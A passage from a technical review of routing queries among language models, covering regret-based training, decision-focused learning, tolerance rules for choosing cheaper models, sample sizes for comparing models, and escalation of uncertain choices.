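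Some of that gain may have come from ignoring the query. At λ = 200 and λ = 300, the softmax router's results were identical to two decimal places across all ten trials, although each trial used newly sampled logs and a newly trained router. The router most likely sent every test query to the same model. If so, a single fixed model beat all the other routers trained on logs at those two settings. The router with complete records still did better, so the queries contained some useful information.

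Noise in the estimates may help explain why softmax regret beat classification. The classifier's label for each query is the model with the highest estimate, so a model that succeeded in the log will often get the label by luck. Softmax regret uses the estimates themselves instead of only the highest one, so their errors can average out over many queries.

The experiment's simulated logs violate an assumption of the doubly robust method, which is that among similar queries, the choice of model doesn't depend on how well each model would have done. In the simulation, a model was about 2.7 times as likely to be picked if its answer was right as if it was wrong, so a model that succeeds on half of some group of queries would appear in the logs to succeed on about 70% of them. This affects all the methods trained on the logs, so the comparison between them is still informative. Real logs could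 give different results, because a real router selects a model before any answer's correctness is known.

Training on regret also fits a router to one value of λ. Tsiourvas and colleagues addressed this with a network that combines two routers trained at neighbouring values. They tested it on SPROUT at five new values of λ. Compared with a router trained for the exact value, it was slightly better at one and at most 0.6 points worse at the other four.

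### Removing the errors that don't affect the choice

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) proves that, for a smoothed problem, the gradient of regret is the prediction error with the parts that can't affect the decision removed and the rest rescaled by the curvature of the objective. The paper's method, PEAR, computes this gradient directly.

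PEAR is easy to work out by hand when choosing one of K candidates. Predictor B scored three candidates at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, with errors of −0.22, −0.31 and −0.30. With a quadratic penalty of strength 0.2, candidate 1 gets 75% of the selection, candidate 2 gets 25% and candidate 3 gets none. PEAR therefore leaves out the error on candidate 3. It then subtracts the average error of the other two, −0.265, which leaves errors of 0.045 and −0.045. Training on these remaining errors would shrink B's predicted lead of 0.10 for candidate 1 over candidate 2 towards the true lead of 0.01.

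If every candidate has a share of the selection, PEAR removes exactly the error in the query average, just as Cossock and Zhang's regression does when it can add any constant to a query's predictions. The two methods differ when some candidates have no share.

The flat regions remain, though. With a penalty below 0.1, candidate 1 would get the whole selection and the gradient would be zero. Lee and colleagues add back some of the removed error when the gradient is weak, but they scale this addition to the gradient's size, so it can't help where the gradient is zero.

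They tested PEAR on finding the lowest-cost path across a grid. The predictor was linear, but the true costs followed polynomials of increasing degree, so the predictor became less suitable as the degree rose. The table shows regret as a percentage of the cost of the best path, averaged over five runs.

| Degree of the true costs | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
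| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

Both decision-focused methods, PEAR and SPO+, did far better than squared error when the costs were strongly curved, but all three methods were close at degree 2. PEAR and SPO+ differed little compared with the variation between runs. PEAR's advantage was clearer on a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limit). At degree 8, its regret was 0.44%, compared with 0.76% for SPO+ and 2.29% for squared error.

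Mandi and Mahmutoğulları's group also used linear predictors on curved data. Across path-finding, knapsack and facility-location problems, minimising a surrogate gave lower regret on new data than minimising smoothed regret directly. Their fastest method cut training time by about two-thirds or more on many of the problems, but a router would gain little from this. The time is spent solving a hard optimisation problem for each training example, whereas a router only has to pick the highest of a few scores, which takes almost no time.

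Decision-focused training can also make a predictor harder to reuse. When Lee and colleagues swapped the start and end of the path after training, the decision-focused methods got much worse, and the predictor trained on squared error held up best. On the knapsack problem, however, a tighter limit hurt the squared-error predictor more. Routers face similar changes when an operator adds a model or a budget rules one out. Training on regret does little to correct the score of a model that was never close to being selected, and that score may matter once the stronger models are unavailable.

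### When ordinary score fitting does better

In both the two-road and grid cases, the predictor was too simple to represent the true scores, which statisticians call *misspecification*. Qian and Murphy's straight line gave one patient in six the wrong treatment for the same reason. When a predictor can't be accurate everywhere, it makes sense to choose where its errors occur.

The theory points the other way when the predictor can represent the true scores. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared least squares with direct minimisation of regret on the training data, using the same family of predictors for both. If nothing limits the number of near-ties, their guarantees for the two methods shrink at about the same rate, 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Under the margin condition, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the rates become

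least squares: n^(−(1+α)/2)

direct minimisation: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

With α = 1, these rates are 1/n for least squares and n^(−2/3) for direct minimisation. Cutting regret to a hundredth would take 100 times as much data with least squares and 1,000 times as much with direct minimisation. The result for least squares also requires its errors to be small on nearly every query, not just on average.

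A small example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose the true advantage of one option over another is X, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the predictor has to learn the point at which the advantage changes sign. Least squares uses the size of every observed advantage to locate this point. Direct minimisation uses only the choices each possible point would lead to, so it can't distinguish between two points in the same gap between training examples. Hu and colleagues simulated this 500 times at each sample size, from 32 to 2,048 examples. Regret fell as n^(−1.02) with least squares and n^(−0.67) with direct minimisation, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

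Their proofs don't cover SPO+, but they tested it on a grid like the one Lee and colleagues used later. Least squares did better when the predictor had the correct form, while SPO+ did better with a linear predictor that was too simple, although its regret was still high. With a flexible predictor that could approximate many shapes, least squares did almost as well as with the correct form, and SPO+ did worse. Part of the reason may be that, for larger samples, SPO+ with the flexible predictor had to use a less exact training method. In these tests, replacing the simple predictor with a flexible one helped more than changing the loss.

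Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reached a similar conclusion for decisions that vary smoothly, such as how much stock to order. Elmachtoub had helped to introduce SPO+. The paper shows that if the model is correct and there is enough data, estimating it first is no more likely than training on decisions to produce regret above any given level. The reverse is true when the model is wrong.

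For smooth decisions, regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, makes those errors as small as possible in large samples. This proof doesn't carry over to routers, because a router's choice jumps from one model to another instead of changing smoothly. Hu and colleagues' results do apply, since they cover any choice from a finite set.

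Training on regret is therefore most promising for a router that has to be simple, perhaps so that it runs quickly or so that someone can understand its rules. A linear router on a fixed text encoder, for example, could well be too simple to fit the true scores. Score fitting is better when the predictor is flexible, data is plentiful, and the operator needs the scores for other purposes, such as adjusting to new prices.

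Neither method can make up for information that the query doesn't contain. If missing information causes most of the gap between routers and the oracle, as the evidence on hard queries suggests, changing the loss can close only a small part of it.

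## What should a system do when the leading candidates cannot be separated?

Suppose a router's two highest scores on a query are 0.82 and 0.80, and its errors are typically around 0.05. The lead is then only weak evidence that the first model is better. Without changing the predictor, the system can pick the cheaper of the two or gather more evidence before choosing.

### Choosing the cheaper of two close models

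*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a common rule in which the system chooses the cheapest model whose score is within a tolerance δ of the highest. EquiRouter learns a similar preference during training. The tolerance rule applies after the scores are computed, so the operator can change δ or the prices without retraining.

Suppose three models have scores of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70 and cost $10, $4 and $1 per 1,000 queries. Assume for now that the scores are exactly right.

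| Tolerance | Models within it | Selected model | Cost per 1,000 queries | Saving | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $10 | none | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1 and 2 | 2 | $4 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | all three | 3 | $1 | 90% | 0.12 |

On 1,000 such queries, a tolerance of 0.03 saves $6 and produces 20 more wrong answers, a saving of 30 cents per additional wrong answer. Widening the tolerance to 0.15 saves another $3 but adds 100 more wrong answers, a saving of 3 cents for each. An operator who values a correct answer at 10 cents should therefore accept a tolerance of 0.03 but not widen it to 0.15.

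The weakness of this rule is that it doesn't account for the size of the saving. The system would pick model 2 even if that model cost $9.99. Subtracting a price penalty from each score avoids this, but doesn't limit how much quality the system gives up on a single query. A tolerance of δ limits the regret to δ + 2ε if every score is within ε of the truth, by the same argument that gave 2ε for picking the highest score. With a tolerance of 0.03 and errors of up to 0.05, the system could lose as much as 0.13.

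*IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that Amazon runs with a version of this rule. The user sets a tolerance τ, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted score is at least (1 − τ) times the highest. The permitted gap therefore shrinks when every model's predicted score is low. At τ = 0.05, the gap is 0.04 if the highest score is 0.80 and 0.02 if the highest score is 0.40.

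With models from the Claude family, this router matched the average quality of the strongest model at 43.9% lower cost. Accepting 95% of that quality raised the saving to 73.0%. A classifier modelled on RouteLLM saved 42.5% and 71.2% at the same two targets, so the better predictor added less than two percentage points. "Quality" here means a reward model's average score, so a 5% loss doesn't mean 5% more wrong answers. The savings are also slightly overstated if, as the definition suggests, they were measured at the point on the test curve where each router reached its target, because an operator has to fix the tolerance beforehand.

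### Setting the tolerance on held-out data

The operator needs queries that were not used to train the predictor, with a recorded score and cost for every model. The operator can then easily replay the rule at several tolerances, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and record the average quality and cost at each. The best setting is usually the cheapest one whose loss of quality is acceptable after allowing for sampling error.

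That allowance can be large. Suppose that, on 2,000 held-out queries, raising the tolerance changes 30 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The measured loss is 10 answers, or 0.5 percentage points. Its standard error is about 7 answers (√50), or 0.35 points, so the true loss could easily be 1 point. An operator who can't accept a loss of 1 point should choose a smaller tolerance or collect more data.

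Lai and colleagues used a tolerance of zero for right-or-wrong grades, which makes sense for recorded results. It is much less useful for predicted probabilities, which are almost never equal, so the router would still choose a more expensive candidate for a lead of 0.001.

The cheapest setting that passes a test can still fail on new queries. In Hu and colleagues' audit, 32% of the routers chosen this way missed a promised limit, by 3.15 percentage points on average. Choosing the router on one sample and checking it on another helped only partly. The operator then found a router to deploy in 63% of cases, and 21% of those routers still missed the limit.

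The cautious rule brought failures below 1% mostly by replacing the apparent winner with a different router, which it did in 77% of cases. It deployed nothing in 14%. The routers it deployed cost about 2.4 times as much per query, although the two averages cover somewhat different sets of deployments.

A larger audit sample improved both sides of this trade-off. When Hu and colleagues raised the sample from 10% of the data to 40%, the cautious rule deployed a router in 86.6% of cases instead of 83.6%, and the share of all cases that ended in a broken promise fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

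### How many tests it takes to find the better model

Running the models repeatedly on a single query is rarely practical, because detecting a small difference between them can take thousands of runs. It is more practical to find out which model is better on a whole type of query, because the operator can use the result many times.

Statisticians call this problem *ranking and selection*. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer proposed that experimenters first state the smallest difference they care about, then run enough tests to pick the best candidate with a chosen probability whenever it leads by at least that much. Smaller leads fall in the *indifference zone*, where the procedure does not guarantee anything about which candidate is picked. With only two candidates, either choice is then acceptable, because picking the worse one loses less than the experimenter cares about.

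The earlier calculation for repeated runs on one query also works for separate test items. If two models have accuracies near 80% and each answers its own n items, a 95% chance of picking the better one requires

n = 1.645² × 0.32 / D²,

where D is the margin and 0.32 is the sum of the two models' variances. That is about 8,700 items for each model at a margin of 1 point, and about 350 at 5 points. With ten models, nine of them 1 point behind the best, Bechhofer's method needs about 18,700 items for each, because there are more rivals that could get lucky.

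Testing both models on the same items usually takes fewer. An item that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes no noise to the comparison. If d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, the formula becomes

n = 1.645² × (d − D²) / D².

Models tend to fail on the same questions. If exactly one of two models is right on only 10% of items (d = 10%), separating them at a 1-point margin takes about 2,700 items, with both models answering every item. If their successes are independent, d is about 32% and the formula gives 8,700 again. If they never fail on the same item, d is about 40% and the comparison takes about 10,800 items.

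In *best-arm identification*, the tester uses the results so far to decide which candidate to test next. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of tests each candidate needs is proportional to one over the square of its gap to the best. Suppose the best of ten models is right 80% of the time, the second 79%, and the other eight 60%. Each of the eight needs about 1/400 as many tests as each of the leading two, so the tester can drop them early. Testing all ten equally would take about five times as many tests in total.

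Each check of the results gives the worse model another chance to be ahead by luck, so an ordinary significance test after each batch would pick it too often. Sequential methods allow for this with wider intervals. Nearly all the testing they require goes to the closest pair, which may be a poor use of money. An operator who doesn't care about a 1-point difference could stop once the eight weak models have been eliminated and choose the cheaper of the remaining two.

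### When more testing can't settle the choice

More testing doesn't remove consistent errors in the scoring. Khosravi and Huo study this problem for a company that assigns one model to each type of work under a fixed budget. Their method checks whether the remaining uncertainty could change the assignment.

The system first finds the best assignment using the estimated scores. It then lowers the score of every chosen model as far as the evidence allows, raises all the others as far as possible, and solves the problem again. If the original assignment is still the best, no set of scores consistent with the evidence would make another one better. With one type of work and no budget limit, this is easy to check by hand. A model estimated at 0.82 beats one at 0.78 if each estimate could be wrong by at most 0.01, since the worst case is 0.81 against 0.79. If each could be wrong by 0.03, the worst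 case is 0.79 against 0.81, so either model could be better.

Khosravi and Huo measured how wide these ranges could be on LLMRouterBench before the best assignment changed. The median width was 0.046 at a budget 1.25 times the lowest possible, but only 0.003 at eight times the lowest, because a larger budget allows more alternatives. They then took a realistic width from a video service's log by comparing clicks with the likes that clicks stood in for. The median width there was 0.128, and at that width the test settled only one of 210 cases.

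Khosravi and Huo found an even wider range, 0.336, for judges on LMArena data, which is more relevant to grading language models than clicks on videos are. The test is more open to criticism for assuming that every error goes against the current choice, so an assignment that fails it may still be the right one.

The test also helps decide which models to evaluate next, because only evaluating models on which the two solutions differ can settle the disagreement. With accurate grading and a budget for testing about a third of the combinations of model and type of work, this approach cut the loss from relying on biased production logs by 32%. Unlimited tests of the same kind would have cut it only slightly more.

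### Which close calls to escalate

Another option is to send uncertain choices to a stronger judge or a person. Landesberg found that escalating the queries with the closest top two scores worked barely better than escalating queries at random.

On 500 prompts, Landesberg measured how much quality the system would gain by replacing the judge's pick with the answer with the highest reference score. The table shows how well three signals predicted that gain.

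| Signal | Correlation with the gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Disagreement among five repeated scores | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Width of the judge's stated interval | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

The last signal was the width of a 95% interval that the judge gave with each score. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but escalation still helped more on prompts with wider intervals. When Landesberg escalated a quarter of the prompts, choosing them by interval width captured 26% of the largest possible gain, compared with 5% when choosing them by predicted margin. However, the signal isn't very stable: the correlation was 0.13 on math problems and 0.10 in a separate test on 300 prompts.

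Part of the margin's failure is specific to this judge, which scored candidates as tied for first place so often that the margin was almost always zero. The margin might work better with a judge that gives finer scores.

More generally, the predicted margin is the true margin plus the difference between two errors, so it can be small when the true margin is large, or large entirely because of error. The value of escalating depends on how likely the pick is to be wrong and how much a wrong pick loses, and the predicted margin alone is not enough to determine either.

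For example, suppose the true difference between two candidates averages zero across queries, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that both the true differences and the prediction errors are normally distributed. On one query the predicted lead is 0.01 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.07. On another, the lead is 0.10 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.20. Picking the leader loses 0.022 on average in the first case and 0.035 in the second, so the second query is the better one to escalate, even though its predicted lead is ten times as large.

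Neither is worth much. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, even a perfect judge would be worth only about a third of a cent on the second query, less than the cost of one call to the most expensive model in the pricing example.

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between error that a better source could remove and error that no source could. When a model has a 50% chance of being right, escalating the query to a better source may help a great deal if the uncertainty comes only from knowledge the model lacks, but it wastes money if the outcome is a coin toss.

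The decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, a system should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule when they make the decision themselves. Qwen3.5-9B followed it 62.0% of the time. Telling it the relative harm of a wrong action raised this to 63.9%, and letting it reason without that information left it at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both. An operator who has reliable probabilities can apply the threshold in ordinary code and avoid these mistakes.

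Repeated scoring can also improve the choice without a stronger judge. Averaging five scores for each of four answers raised the accuracy of Landesberg's judge from 48.4% to 51.4%, using 20 calls per prompt. Rescoring only the top two answers, up to three times, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls. This version was supposed to stop early when there was a clear winner, but it rarely could because there were so many ties, so most of the reduction in calls must have come from not rescoring the other two answers.

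### Starting the task before choosing

*The Routing Plateau* suggested that part of an attempted answer might reveal which model will succeed when the query doesn't. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tried this on software bugs. A cheap model works on the bug for a few turns, reading files and running tests. A second model reads the record of those turns and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, an expensive model starts again from the original bug description.

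Son and colleagues plotted the share of bugs fixed against cost, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one. They scaled the plot so that the two models, each used alone, were at opposite corners. The area under the curve was 0.627 when the router was given only the description and 0.780 when it was also given two turns of work.

This improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the test had only 100 bugs. On the full set of 500, the two models fixed 62.4% and 70.4%. If the 100 were similar, the full height of the plot represented about eight bugs, and the gain in area amounted to little more than one extra bug fixed on average. The partial attempts also didn't make the predictions of success more accurate on these bugs. On a second set of bugs from other projects, the area for the same pair of models rose only from 0.555 to 0.567. With GPT-5-mini as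 the cheap model, the area on that second set fell from 0.626 to 0.482.

Son and colleagues also prove that an ideal router does at least as well with the partial attempt as without it, because it could always ignore the extra information. The proof doesn't account for the resources needed to obtain that information. So it is reasonable to expect partial attempts to help on some tasks, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

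When a system can check answers reliably, it can let the cheap model finish and escalate only if the answer fails. Suppose a cheap attempt costs c, an expensive one costs C, and the cheap one succeeds with probability p. The average cost is c + (1 − p)C, which is less than C whenever p is greater than c/C. If the cheap attempt costs a fifth as much, it has to succeed more than a fifth of the time to save money. (This assumes that the expensive attempt costs no more on the queries the cheap one failed, which tend to be harder.)

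*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) evaluates this policy with one model at its lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings, and assumes that an outside check is correct. Software tests can be nearly that reliable. An essay or a piece of advice may have no such check, so the system must rely on a judge again.

How soon to escalate may matter less. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a coding model made several fast attempts before switching to another mode. It solved 216 to 220 exercises when it switched after two failures, 219 to 221 after three, and 215 to 217 after four. Repeating the same setting could change the total by up to four, so these runs don't show which setting is best.

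The result depends more on what the expensive model is given when it takes over. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that a stronger model continuing a weaker one's unfinished coding work with the full history recovered less than half of its usual quality advantage. On hard tasks, giving it a shortened history recovered 65% to 74% of the advantage and still cost less than using the stronger model from the start. This supports Son and colleagues' decision to restart from the original description, though a summary of the first attempt might be cheaper.

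### Using several candidates at once

A system can also avoid choosing in advance by sending the query to several models. *FlexRouter* (2026) selects a set of models so that at least one is likely to be right, and the best set needn't contain the models with the highest scores. Suppose models A and B are right on the same 80% of queries. Model C is right on only 60%, but these include half of the queries that A and B get wrong. At least one model is then right on 90% of queries if the system uses A and C, compared with 80% if it uses A and B.

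*RACER* (2026) instead includes every model that scores above a threshold, so the set is larger when many scores are close. It uses held-out data to set the threshold so that the chance of missing every suitable model stays below a chosen limit. *CopRoute* (2026) also accounts for the fact that models tend to fail on the same queries, so each extra model adds less.

These methods take more compute, since several models have to answer, and the system still has to choose among the answers. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) measured how well different rules make that choice on 9,653 sets of answers from groups of AI agents. At least one answer was correct in 54.9% of the sets, which is the highest score any selection rule could reach. A trained selector picked a correct answer in 49.9%, and every other rule tested was within 6 points of the maximum. Perfect selection would have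 added about 5 points to the trained selector's result, and the remaining 45% of the sets contained no correct answer.
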